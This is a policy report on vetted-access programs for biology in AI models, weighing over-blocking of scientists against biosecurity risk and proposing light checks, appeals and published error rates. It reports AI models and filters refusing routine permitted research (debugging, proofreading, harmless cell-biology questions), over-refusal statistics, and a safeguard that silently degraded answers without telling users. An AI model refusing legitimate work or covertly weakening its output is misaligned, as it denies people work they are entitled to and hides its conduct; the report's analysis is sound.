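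The virologist in Taiwan had asked whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus (the group that includes poliovirus) multiplies in it. The virologist believed the filter had reacted to the words "virus" and "replication". That is possible, but OpenAI may equally have meant to restrict detailed questions about how viruses multiply, in which case a better classifier wouldn't help.

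Other complaints concern routine work. csernab reported being blocked when debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results, and said the blocks had become more common since OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In the other thread, a researcher couldn't get ChatGPT to proofread a finished manuscript. They had tried to register for access, but couldn't because they were an individual researcher. A diabetes researcher complained that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, paused for extra checks at every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests. The researcher planned to go back to Claude if the delays continued.

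csernab also thought that trusted access seemed to be available only in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get. The first part may be a misunderstanding, since the terms for OpenAI's mainline models contain no obvious limit by country. Even so, such a misunderstanding reduces coverage, because people who think that they can't apply won't try.

These people describe themselves, and nobody has verified who they are or what they asked. Scientists who get good answers have little reason to start a thread, so the threads can't show how common the blocks are. The immunology student's claim to be limited in half of the work is an impression rather than a count. But the accounts are consistent with each other and with OpenAI's own admission of friction. The blocks probably interrupt some honest scientists, though the accounts don't establish whether they affect one biologist in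 five or one in 500.

### How much a fallback softens the loss

When a filter blocks Fable's users, many still get an answer from Opus 5, while people in OpenAI's forum describe getting a notice instead. OpenAI's users could therefore lose more than Anthropic's from an equally broad filter.

One of Anthropic's tests suggests that the difference between models can be small. The task is to design a new protein that attaches to a chosen target, an early step in making some drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. Opus 5.5 also did better than the 79.1% scored by Mythos 5.1, the model that the first vetted life scientists used in September.

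Someone outside the vetted tier would lose very little on this task if they could use Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But the public version has its own filters, and the fallback for Fable 5.2 is the older Opus 5. For protein design, whether the filters let a model answer probably matters more to an outsider than which model they can use. This result comes from a single test by the company that sells the models, and the gap may be wider for harder work, such as planning a series of experiments.

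### What data would measure the loss

The developers could settle part of the question with records they should already have. For each program, they could publish the number of applications and approvals, the median wait and the main reasons for rejection, broken down by country and type of organization. These figures would show whether universities lack access mostly because few apply, which OpenAI could fix with a simpler contract, or because OpenAI reviewed them and decided to keep them out.

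Counting approvals would show how many organizations get in, but not how much of the demand they represent. To estimate that, a developer could take a random sample of blocked biology requests, remove personal details, and have outside experts sort the requests by purpose and likely value. It could then check what share of similar requests comes from vetted customers. The estimate would still miss people who had stopped asking, who may have lost the most.

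A survey could reach those people by drawing names at random from recent biology papers and grants in several countries, including some from small institutions, instead of recruiting through a complaints forum. It would ask whether a model had blocked a legitimate request in the past month and what happened next, since someone who dropped an experiment may have lost far more than someone who got the answer from another model in five minutes. Community laboratories and independent scientists would need a separate sample, because many of them publish little and hold no grants.

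Any comparison of the vetted model's answers with the fallback's should count the fallback's refusals, because an average over only the questions it answered would leave out the users it refused.

None of these methods would measure how vetted access affects research itself. OpenAI could test this with GPT-Rosalind, which has limited places. If it has more qualified applicants than it can admit, it could choose among them by lottery. After six months, it could compare those admitted with those turned away on how many analyses they finished, how long those took and how often they had to abandon one. Without a lottery, the comparison would be much less convincing, because the organizations that get in first probably have the most staff and money and would be likely to do better anyway.

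## Who should have to prove what

Critics object in principle to vetted access, questioning whether a scientist should have to apply at all and what the developer owes her in return. Better figures on applications and rejections would show whom the vetted tiers leave out, but they wouldn't answer these questions. In their objection, the critics conflate three burdens of proof. The *burden of danger* is showing that a category of requests is risky enough to block. The *burden of legitimacy* is showing that a particular user has a good reason to ask. The *burden of error* is showing that the filter blocked something it should have let through.

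### How a vetted tier moves burdens onto users

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer Joshua Quick's question about how saponin breaks open human cells. A developer without a vetted tier can serve someone like Quick only by improving its filter. Proof of who he is would not help, and if enough people complain, the developer has to find out what went wrong. A developer with a tier can tell him to apply. He would have to document his employer, his purpose and his laboratory's security to get an answer that, by BioTIER's classification, anyone should get. The company would be treating its own mistake as a credential he lacks, so he would have to prove his legitimacy and also bear the consequences of the company's error. The academic whose overnight Codex job stopped got this kind of response, a notice that eligible researchers could apply.

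A vetted-access tier can also hide a filter's mistakes from the developer. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 people a month, and 50 of them complain. If 35 of those who complain work at institutions that the tier admits, complaints fall to 15 once they have access. The filter makes as many mistakes per question as before, but the customers with the most influence have stopped reporting them.

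One sensible approach is to place each burden of proof on whoever has the relevant information. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, told TIME in April 2026 that "Science research and making a bioweapon look very similar" (Jaano Junction, *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*). A university scientist can't prove that her work is legitimate through her message alone, but she can usually document it, which is a good reason to ask her for evidence when her request really is dual-use.

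A researcher whose request is blocked should not have to prove that the filter was wrong, because the developer has far more of the evidence. The developer has the rules, the classifier's scores and the record of everything else the filter blocked that day. The researcher sees a single block and may not know which rule caused it, or whether the refusal came from the filter or the model itself. LatchBio had to run a controlled test to distinguish filter refusals from model refusals. It asked AI agents only to judge whether a research task should go ahead, not to do the task. In one setup with GPT-5.5, 60% of the routine tasks ended in a refusal, and two-thirds of those refusals came from the provider's filter, so the filter blocked 40% of the requests to judge a routine task.

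A user can't contest a block she doesn't know about. The system card Anthropic released with Fable 5 described a safeguard that would detect requests about developing advanced language models and make the model less effective without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). Fable's biology filter already notified users when it switched them to a weaker model, so biologists at least knew when it had affected them.

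### What critics want the developer to show

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants strong regulation of a new one must show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad. An anonymous biologist wrote the essay in June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline under the US government's order. The biologist contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments built to kill people, with the products companies build, mostly because customers want them. The biologist also thinks that AI and biology both advance gradually, which gives governments time to respond to evidence instead of acting on imagined disasters. As a warning, the biologist notes that the United States once put cryptography on its list of munitions.

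This is a demand on governments, and it doesn't directly apply to a company's filter. A company that declines to answer certain questions isn't banning anything, and its customers can use another company's model. But the difference is smaller if no other model is as good, or if the government helps design the exemption, as it did with Anthropic's verification program. The biologist fears that regulators might one day require every new model to have the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch.

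The complaint about evidence applies equally to a private filter. Anthropic justifies its safeguards partly with tests of tasks such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but the biologist points out that outsiders can't inspect the test data, the model's outputs or the grading. The biologist instead spent about an hour on BioMysteryBench, a computational biology benchmark that Anthropic makes available to outsiders, and reported several errors. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it are from a mouse. In another, the sample that supposedly contains a contaminant shows no sign of it.

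The biologist admits that some of these criticisms may be mistaken. Errors in one benchmark make it harder to accept tests on trust, though they don't prove that Anthropic's biosecurity tests are bad. Anthropic has a plausible reason to keep some of its tests secret, because a detailed test of how to evade DNA screening could teach people to evade it. The critic has commercial ties too. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers, sponsored the post, which relies on two of the company's essays.

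Other sceptics ask for less. Willison (2026) quotes the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, who thinks talk of AI and bioweapons leaves too much to the imagination and wants biologists or people with experience of such weapons to weigh in. Several specialists commented on Anthropic's misuse report around the same time or later, and they disagree about what it shows. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese edition of an article from September 2026, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

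Anthropic has offered two kinds of evidence for the danger. The first is the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. This is evidence that capable attackers exist, but not that Fable would help them much. The second is Anthropic's own capability assessments, which it says show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That claim most needs outside confirmation, because the case for blocking dual-use biology depends on it.

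### How much proof unequal stakes require

Defenders can reply that the critics set the standard of proof too high, because many people could die if a developer wrongly leaves a category open, whereas researchers lose time if it wrongly blocks one. A developer that waits for firm evidence may not get it until there is an attack.

A small calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose that blocking a harmless category costs one unit, leaving a dangerous one open costs 99, and *p* is the chance that the category is dangerous. Leaving leakage aside, blocking is worthwhile if

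99p > 1 − p,

which means that *p* must exceed 1%. If leaving a dangerous category open would cost 999 units, a chance above 0.1% is enough. A vetted tier lowers the bar further by making mistaken blocks cheaper. If it halves their cost, the required chance falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

A vetted-access tier can therefore legitimately reduce the evidence of danger a developer needs to justify restricting the public model. A restriction that does less damage requires less evidence, just as a court requires less evidence to impose a small fine than to send someone to prison. But a tier reduces the damage only for people who can get into it.

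The anonymous biologist identifies a weakness in this reply. If a larger imagined catastrophe always means that less evidence is enough, people can justify blocking almost anything by imagining a bad enough outcome. In the example, a critic who puts the chance of danger at 0.05% and a defender who puts it at 2% will disagree about the block even at 999 units, and they can't determine which figure is closer from any laboratory trial so far. The argument from unequal stakes is sound only if the developer's estimate can go down as well as up. Anthropic would have to say which results would persuade it to open a category, and thezvi complains that it doesn't say in advance what would change its mind.

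Users cannot always recover from a mistaken block. A chemist can rerun an analysis next month, but if a block delays a treatment, a patient who dies waiting for it has lost as much as someone killed in an attack. Defenders of stricter limits can still argue that an engineered pandemic would kill far more people, but that argument depends on the number and probability of deaths, since wrongly blocking a request and wrongly allowing one can both be fatal.

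The most quoted endorsement of strictness from someone who bears some of the burden comes from TIME's interview with James Diggans, vice president of policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order. The article describes chatbots that refuse to discuss which mutations make the Covid virus more transmissible. Diggans called this frustrating for researchers but said, "I think it’s the right thing to do."

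Diggans's opinion matters because he knows both the science and the risks of selling to strangers. But he works for an established company that could plausibly qualify for vetted access, and he was judging refusals on a subject close to the most dangerous kind of virology, so his remark doesn't extend to a scientist who has no institution to apply through, or to a blocked question about diagnosing patients.

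The same article reports doubts about the evidence. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that people are known to want to carry out cyberattacks and to do so, but that there is no comparable sample for biology. According to Jaano Junction, it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted GPT-Rosalind in particular. A spokesperson said that trusted access let the company offer more capable systems to verified users sooner. This explains the appeal of a vetted tier, but not what dangerous things the public could do with GPT-Rosalind.

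### Whether institutions have earned more trust

In Malone News' *The AI They Don't Want You to Have*, Robert Malone, a physician and prominent critic of Covid-19 vaccines, asks what evidence shows that powerful biological AI is too dangerous for independent scientists and small laboratories but safe with governments and the institutions they approve. He accepts that the technology poses real biosecurity risks. But he argues that federal agencies funded risky virus research for years and then resisted attempts by Congress to find out about it, which makes them poor candidates for special trust. He calls limiting access in this way a concentration of power.

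Malone bases part of his case on the claim that strong evidence links US-supported research to the development of the virus that causes Covid-19, but scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. He doesn't need that claim, though, because the anthrax letters and Biopreparat already show that a respectable employer can't guarantee good conduct, and that an institution is a weak check on its staff if it conceals its own failures.

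The best reply is that a vetted tier can reduce risk even if approved scientists are no more honest than anyone else. Suppose one person in a million would misuse a model, both among ten million anonymous users and among 10,000 approved scientists. Opening the model to all the anonymous users would let in ten attackers on average, while opening it only to the approved scientists would let in 0.01. Even if each approved scientist could do 100 times as much damage as an anonymous user, the expected harm from the approved group would be only a tenth as large. Investigators would also know who had access.

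Yet this reply supports Malone on one point, because the benefit in the example comes from admitting few people and knowing who they are. Ten thousand independent scientists who had proved their identity and explained their work would pose the same risk under the same assumptions. To justify excluding them, a developer has to show that institutions reduce the risk further, for example through supervisors who would notice misuse. OpenAI asks for that kind of oversight, which may well help, but neither company has published evidence of how much.

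If government laboratories are as careless as Malone believes, a developer has reason to refuse to help them too, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. The laboratories' failures don't make it safer to give the same help to millions of unvetted users.

### Companies that decide who counts as a scientist

Another objection is that AI companies shouldn't make decisions about access alone. US Representative Mark DeSaulnier told TIME he thought the federal government had a role in such decisions for powerful models. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, compared them to limits on toxic pollutants in drinking water, which society doesn't let companies set for themselves.

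The US government has had a chance to take on more of this role. President Trump was due to sign an executive order that would have created a process for reviewing the most powerful models before release, but he postponed it hours beforehand. A little over a week later, OpenAI expanded access to GPT-Rosalind, and R&D World concluded that the company was setting its own terms for early government access in biology.

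Anthropic's position is more delicate because it has begun to do biology itself. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils ‘Claude Science’ for scientific research* (2026) reports that the company is starting its own drug programs at the pre-clinical stage, before trials in people. Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) reported in September that the company had opened a laboratory. A company has a conflict of interest, however carefully it behaves, if it searches for drugs and also decides which other researchers may use its best model.

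There is no evidence that Anthropic has turned down a competitor. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said its own drug programs would focus on neglected diseases that conventional drug companies may not find attractive, so it competes little with them for now. Anthropic also earns money from every drug company it admits. But since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish its rejections, outsiders couldn't detect favouritism.

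Developers seem more likely to put off small applicants for commercial reasons than out of hostility. A large customer may spend many times what it costs to check it. An independent scientist with a $60 project may not cover the cost of having an employee read her application, and a single bad approval could embarrass the company for years. Developers therefore have a reason to leave small applicants until last.

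Handing the decision to a government would still leave problems. Batalis warned that "legitimate" is harder to define for researchers outside US institutions, and the suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that a government may care more about nationality than about science. But a public authority at least has duties to the people it refuses, which a private company mostly lacks.

### How other controls divide the burdens

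Biologists already accept controls that require them to prove who they are, so having to prove they are legitimate is not new. The controls most similar to the AI programs still differ from them in how much they restrict and who decides.

| Control | What it restricts | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select-agent rules | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | Federal health and agriculture departments, with FBI checks on people | Written appeal for laboratories and individuals |
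| Controlled-access health data | Particular datasets about identifiable or potentially identifiable people | Usually a committee at the body that holds the data | Varies; applicants can often revise and resubmit |
| February 2026 proposal in *Science* | A narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data | Governments | None apparent |
| Public default and vetted tier for Fable | AI help with whole subjects, including virology, toxicology and molecular design | Anthropic | None apparent |

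The select-agent rules are strict, but they require the government to justify publicly which organisms and toxins it treats as dangerous. It lists several dozen, including the anthrax bacterium and ricin, and must review the list at least every two years. Scientists can ask it to exclude a weakened strain. Laboratories must register, and everyone who handles the material must pass a security check. The rules cover only the material, so anyone may still read about anthrax or ask an expert how it causes disease. This makes them a good precedent for checking people who want dangerous organisms, but a much weaker one for checking people who want an explanation.

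Health data are a closer comparison because the restricted thing is information. The US National Institutes of Health keeps genetic data from many research volunteers in an archive called dbGaP. A researcher requests a dataset for a stated purpose, an official at her institution supports the request, and a committee compares the purpose with what the volunteers agreed to. Defenders of vetted-access programs can cite this as a precedent for relying on institutions. Like those programs, it shuts out most independent scientists. But each restriction has a specific reason, because the data come from a known study whose volunteers allowed only some uses. A biologist who can't get one dataset can still use the rest of the literature and ask any question she likes.

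More than 100 researchers endorsed the proposal in *Science* to apply the same approach to biosecurity. Newsmax reports that they want governments to limit public access to a small part of new pathogen data while leaving most biological data open. They also want governments to reassess the limits regularly and ensure the rules don't exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries.

Defenders can cite the proposal as evidence that many scientists accept vetted access in principle, but it doesn't endorse a block on whole fields. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who co-wrote it, said legitimate researchers should get the data but nobody should post them where others can download them anonymously. She also said her concern wasn't off-the-shelf chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The researchers were worried about future models that developers might train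 on sensitive virus data, and they judged that the consumer chatbots of the time couldn't design pathogens. That judgement may be out of date, because Anthropic's more worrying test results came a few months later.

Pannu acknowledged that no expert-backed framework identifies which datasets are dangerous. The proposal aims for a narrow band of data, but nobody has yet listed what that band would include. Governments that adopted the proposal would face the same burden of showing danger as Anthropic, though over a much smaller area.

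A developer can reasonably argue for a boundary broader than a list. There are far more possible questions than pathogens, and a filter that stopped only listed topics would miss a new design or a dangerous request broken into harmless parts. But a broader boundary also blocks more innocent people, which makes the lack of an appeal more serious. A scientist who fails a select-agent check can challenge the decision. OpenAI tells organizations it can't admit to GPT-Rosalind that they "may be eligible for future access", but this gives them no way to contest the reason they were refused.

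Companies can also do the checking under government rules. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a US Senate bill, introduced in February 2026, that would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify their customers, which is now voluntary. A company such as Twist Bioscience would still examine each customer, but Congress and federal officials would decide what it had to look for. AI developers currently decide what to look for and also examine the customers themselves.

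### Testing whether tiers entrench strict defaults

The critics also predict that a developer's default public limits will stay strict, or become stricter, after a vetted tier opens, because the tier reduces the pressure to loosen them. The timing of Anthropic's releases from June to November 2026 offers a first test of this prediction.

| Date | Event | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked, before biologists have an open way to apply | Defenders, because the tier can't have caused the block by relieving complaints |
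| 7 August | Anthropic loosens the filter, still with no open way to apply | Critics slightly, because pressure on the filter worked while there was no alternative |
| September | Anthropic enrols its first participants and apparently opens applications | Neither |
| Later in September | Opus 5.5 arrives with what looks like a stricter biology filter than Opus 5's | Critics |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 blocks less biology than Fable 5.1 | Defenders |

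The June evidence is less clear than the table suggests. HLTH (2026) reported two days after the launch that selected biology researchers had access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic's biology program had yet to start. If some did, a closed tier existed from the beginning, but it can't have much helped biologists who had no way to apply. Anthropic had also already planned a wider program, and that prospect may have made a near-total block easier to accept inside the company, even though hardly anyone could use such a tier yet.

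Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch, as mattsbiodefense recorded in *Five Things* (2026), and the public had used it for only about 40 days in total when Anthropic loosened the launch filter. Critics can take this as a sign of how fast a developer works when frustrated customers have no alternative. Defenders can answer that Anthropic had called the filter too broad from the start and was already refining it.

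Both sides can also explain why the August change helped patients and students but left professional biology blocked. The critics would expect this if the promise of a vetted-access tier had removed the need to improve the filter for professionals. But the subjects that stayed blocked are also the ones Anthropic considers most dangerous, so it might have kept blocking them even if it had planned no tier.

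The verification program was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs, and Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment soon. Opus 5.5 came out later that month. It refused Quick's question, which Opus 5 had answered, but a single question is weak evidence that its filter was stricter. The timing fits the critics' view, but the model's abilities could also explain a stricter filter. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 did better at protein design than Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. A company that applied the same standard of risk to every model would have tightened the filter on Opus 5.5 whether or not it offered vetted access.

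Anthropic now describes the program as giving life scientists more permissive safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Mythos. If scientists come to need verification for useful answers even from Opus, the fallback for Fable's blocked requests, they will have to prove their legitimacy in more cases than before. But Anthropic's earlier models also had biology filters, with exemptions that it granted by hand, so the wider program may simply ease existing restrictions for more people.

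Fable 5.2 is the clearest evidence against entrenchment. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply for access and could have answered every complaint by pointing to the application form, but it still reduced the blocks. This shows that a vetted tier doesn't always stop public limits from loosening, although they might have loosened faster without one. Most professional biology, where the critics' prediction applies most directly, also remained blocked.

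This sequence can't establish that the program made the default stricter or looser. The default changed twice after the program opened, once apparently towards strictness and once away from it. If the tier had no effect and each change was as likely to go one way as the other, we would see one change in each direction half the time. Anthropic also released stronger models, improved its classifiers and faced public criticism during the same months, and any of these could have moved the default.

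Other companies' records are also inconclusive. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of BioTIER's dangerous and dual-use prompts in July than in May, even though OpenAI had launched GPT-Rosalind in April. That is evidence against entrenchment, but csernab reported more blocks after the release of GPT-5.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter between May and July, but nothing suggests that a vetted tier was the reason.

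A better test would compare requests that a vetted-access tier covers with similarly risky requests that it doesn't, across several developers and over a longer period. If the critics are right, filters should improve more slowly for the requests that vetted customers no longer complain about. BioTIER's 149 dual-use prompts could provide some of the data if its researchers ran them on every major release and recorded when each developer opened or widened its program. The researchers would also need to account for models becoming more capable, because a developer has reason to block answers from a stronger model that it would have allowed from a weaker one.

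## Ways to restrict the public less while keeping a vetted tier

A developer can keep its vetted tier and do more for people outside it, whether or not such tiers entrench strict defaults. It could run light checks on individuals, let institutions vouch for them, give a weaker answer instead of refusing, hear appeals, and publish its error rates.

### Light checks between anonymity and full vetting

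Today, users usually need an organization's backing to get a chatbot to answer dual-use questions that its filter blocks. A lighter check could let them unlock the less dangerous part of the blocked material by verifying their identity.

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) worked out a scheme of this kind for specialised biological tools. It sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. The check for each tool depends on its level and on how people get it. NTI asks less of people who use a tool through an interface, because their requests go to the developer's computers, where the developer can watch for unusual patterns and refuse. Anyone who downloads a whole model can strip out its safeguards and pass it on.

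| Risk of the tool | NTI's example | To download the whole model | To use it under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No check | No check |
| Low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not tested in the laboratory | Email or phone, and an affiliation | No check |
| Medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Firmer proof of identity, a link to the scientific community, and a reason | Email or phone, and an affiliation |
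| High | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | All of that, plus a documented project | Firmer proof of identity, a link to the scientific community, and a reason |

NTI argues that supervised access can also let more people use a tool, because they don't need powerful computers or much technical skill. Claude and ChatGPT already work this way, so NTI's requirements for supervised access are the relevant ones. Even for the riskiest tools, NTI asks only for an ID check or a call, some sign of scientific work such as publications, and a reason for seeking access. Unlike OpenAI's biology program, it doesn't require applicants to have authority to apply on an organization's behalf, so a retired virologist could pass NTI's check but not OpenAI's.

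The comparison is limited because a general model that reads papers, plans experiments and runs other software may be more dangerous than any single tool in the table. NTI also says nobody has established best practices for assigning risk levels.

Light checks would mostly help people with an affiliation but no institutional contract, such as doctoral students and hospital doctors. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the virologist in Taiwan suggested that OpenAI accept an institution's website, ID card or email address as proof. NTI would require similar proof for supervised use of a medium-risk tool. An independent scientist would have to give a "reasonable explanation" instead, which NTI allows but someone has to read and judge. One of NTI's interviewees wanted people rather than automated checks to make such decisions.

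Biologists already use systems like this. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its protein-structure model, and lets academic and other noncommercial users download it. OpenAI already checks IDs for GPT-Rosalind, so it is able to check individuals. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a model for "vetted individuals and organizations", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to let an individual lift the biology limits with a light check alone.

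Asking users to identify themselves could seriously harm their privacy. One of NTI's interviewees said some scientists may hesitate to do so because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. An attacker can also borrow or steal a university email address much more easily than a biosafety certificate, so a light check should unlock only subjects where a few impostors would do little damage.

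*BioTIER* offers one way to draw that line, because it separately tags prompts about the pathogens and toxins covered by select-agent rules. After a light check, a developer could answer questions about measuring how much of an ordinary virus is in a sample, but require full vetting for the tagged subjects. Some explanations may need no check. *BioTIER* found that Anthropic's models are more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

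### Letting institutions vouch for people

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme modelled on the rules that require banks to identify their customers. In the first tier, a researcher applies through her institution, which confirms her identity, role and purpose. The company that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust. In the second, software compares what the tool produces with known pathogens and harmful functions. In the third, the host watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose.

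For example, a vaccine researcher who generates proteins resembling those of influenza would trigger an alert, and a reviewer would let her continue. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes generated the same proteins, the reviewer would examine the case much more closely. Software could temporarily withhold an output, but a person would have to decide whether to suspend a user.

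The scheme would let students and junior researchers at institutions the host trusts get access with one request. It would also spare an AI company from judging thousands of scientists it knows nothing about. In exchange, researchers would have to accept continuous monitoring of unpublished work.

People without an affiliation would need an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet them, oversee their work and risk its own standing if they misused the tool. Feldman and colleagues add that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign that it sees them as a risk.

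That inference is doubtful, because an institution has good reasons to refuse harmless people. Suppose a university would gain one unit of value from sponsoring an outsider and lose 10,000 units if the host cut off all its researchers. It should refuse whenever it sees more than about a one in 10,000 chance of a cutoff, which would exclude nearly everyone it doesn't know well.

An institution's failure to reply may be even weaker evidence against an applicant than a refusal. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a US university that required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda, who had been awarded a 25-seat workspace for scientists, asked whether supervised students could use it with public data. The request generated a ticket but had received no substantive reply 18 days later. This is one case, told by the applicant, and it didn't involve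 restricted biology. But an outsider seeking sponsorship from such a university could easily wait just as long, and nobody should hold the delay against her.

The comparison with banks is also an argument against requiring sponsorship. A bank asks for a customer's identity documents and checks sanctions lists, but it doesn't normally require an employer to vouch for the customer. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to check government lists and convictions for biological weapons offences. A developer could run those checks on an individual without involving an institution.

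Feldman and colleagues didn't design the scheme for chatbots either. They see little reason for unaffiliated people to have independent access to tools that can design pandemic agents, but they contrast those tools with popular language models, which many people use legitimately. They also argue that most designs are useless without laboratory work, which requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration anyway. That argument doesn't apply to a student who wants an explanation or a programmer who analyses public genomes. A developer therefore can't cite the scheme to support refusing them.

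Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of people and institutions whose access they have revoked, so that offenders can't move to another platform. A mistaken entry would then affect an honest scientist on other hosts too. The scheme leaves appeals and review times to each host, which seems inadequate if the penalty applies everywhere. Feldman and colleagues concede that the scheme can't control open-weight models, and that front institutions and careful insiders could get past it.

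Governments could also give independent scientists access to a less restricted model without making them find a sponsor. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes public investment in secure computing environments where approved researchers would work with hazardous data under continuous monitoring. Such an environment could admit independent scientists directly if it also hosted the model. However, the proposal concerns data for training AI, and its agreements cover institutions as well as researchers, so someone would still have to design a way for independent scientists to use a model there.

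### Weaker answers instead of refusals

Falling back to a weaker model helps people who will never apply for vetted access, and it doesn't require them to give up any privacy. Anthropic has relied on this since Fable 5 came out. If a weaker model had taken over when the academic's overnight Codex job stopped, the job might have finished by morning, though with a poorer result.

How much a fallback model helps blocked users depends on the gap between it and the model they were using, which can change quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a general science test, Anthropic measured 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. By that measure, a user whom Fable 5 passed to Opus 5 in August lost little. The next release, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%, but Opus 5 remained the fallback for biology, so blocked users then got a model that solved just over half as many of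 the test's tasks.

A developer can limit this loss by upgrading the fallback whenever it upgrades the main model, but attackers get the better fallback too. Opus 5 wrote most of the poxvirus application in Anthropic's misuse report, so a developer would have to test each new fallback for the same risks as any other public model.

### Appeals against wrong blocks

An appeal would suit someone like Joshua Quick, whose question about patient samples was harmless by BioTIER's standards. He would press a button to dispute the block, without having to prove where he works, and a reviewer with biological training would decide whether the question belonged to the restricted category. If it didn't, he would get his answer and the developer would add the example to the classifier's training data.

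Reviewing appeals could be cheap or expensive, depending on how many users appeal. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a week and each review takes ten minutes. If users appeal 3% of those blocks, the reviews take 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job. If they appeal 20%, the reviews take about 333 hours, or eight to nine full-time jobs. Appeals from correctly blocked users would add to both totals.

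Attackers could also use appeals to find out where the boundary lies. The developer can make this harder by limiting appeals per account and giving the decision without the classifier's score. Because a stranger will read the conversation, the user should decide whether to send it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to offer a formal way to appeal a single biology block, though their support staff may correct some mistakes informally. Lavinda recommends that universities publish who decides on access to outside AI tools, what evidence they need, how long they expect to take and how to appeal. An AI developer could publish the same details about its blocks.

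### Publishing error and approval rates

Anthropic has published relative improvements, such as an 85% drop in how often its biology filter fires on harmless elementary and medical questions. That could mean a fall from 40 blocked questions in 100 to six, or from two to 0.3. Users and critics need the absolute rate to tell whether the problem is serious or minor.

Outsiders can publish some of this data themselves. *BioTIER* has a public tracker that shows how often each model refuses dangerous prompts and how often it answers harmless ones, so a developer can't easily hide that it improved one score by worsening the other. The tracker needs no user data, but only the developer knows how many real people its filter blocks.

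Approval rates can mislead too. Lavinda used two separate AI-assisted readings to examine the public terms of ten programs that give researchers access to AI models or computing power. In both readings, seven programs, including Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, reported no measure of use or outcomes. Lavinda proposes publishing the share of awards that lead to use and how long that takes. If a developer approves 100 organizations, but only 60 get clearance from their own lawyers and IT staff and only 45 start work, the number of approvals is more than twice the number of organizations using the tier.

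Approvals also expire. According to Lavinda's readings, standard access under Anthropic's program lasts 365 days, and access for high-risk work lasts about 182 days. A developer should therefore report how many organizations are using the tier now, rather than how many it has ever approved.

A developer could publish figures on false positives and approvals with little security risk. Publishing which dangerous subjects a filter misses would help attackers, so the developer could show that information to outside auditors instead.

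### A rule for tightening and loosening

A developer could base its public limits in each category on how much of the legitimate demand the vetted tier serves. The rule below was devised for this report, and no developer has adopted it.

1. The developer announces what coverage would make refusing the public worthwhile in a category, using the trade-off formula and its own published estimates.
2. It tightens the public default only once the vetted tier, including any light check, reaches that coverage.
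3. It measures again every six months. It loosens the default if coverage has fallen short, or if open-weight models have caught up so far that the block no longer prevents enough harm.

The most dangerous requests, such as those about how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, would still be blocked. So would any category of request that would be worth refusing for everyone even if there were no vetted tier.

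Mainly professionals ask about designing virus shells for gene therapy. Suppose they make 10,000 legitimate requests, a full answer to each is worth one unit more than the fallback's answer, and applying for access reduces that benefit by a tenth of a unit per request. Suppose also that refusing everyone would avert 6,000 units of harm, and that a tenth of the malicious demand gets into the tier. The tier would then need to cover about 51% of the legitimate requests for the public restriction to be justified.

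If the new tier covers only 24%, tightening would lose 2,440 units more than it saves, so the developer waits. Once more universities join and coverage reaches 58%, tightening yields a net gain of 620 units. Later, open-weight models improve until the block averts only 3,000 units of harm. The required coverage rises to 81%, and the developer loosens the default even though its tier serves as many people as before.

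Suppose students ask 100,000 questions about how viruses enter cells and multiply, and answering each one is worth only 0.05 units more than giving the fallback's answer. A full application still takes away 0.1 units per request, which is more than a student would gain, so no student would apply and the tier would cover nobody. If refusing the public prevented 3,000 units of harm, it would also destroy 5,000 units of value.

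A university email check might cost only 0.005 units per request but let in 30% of the malicious demand. The developer would then need about 64% coverage.

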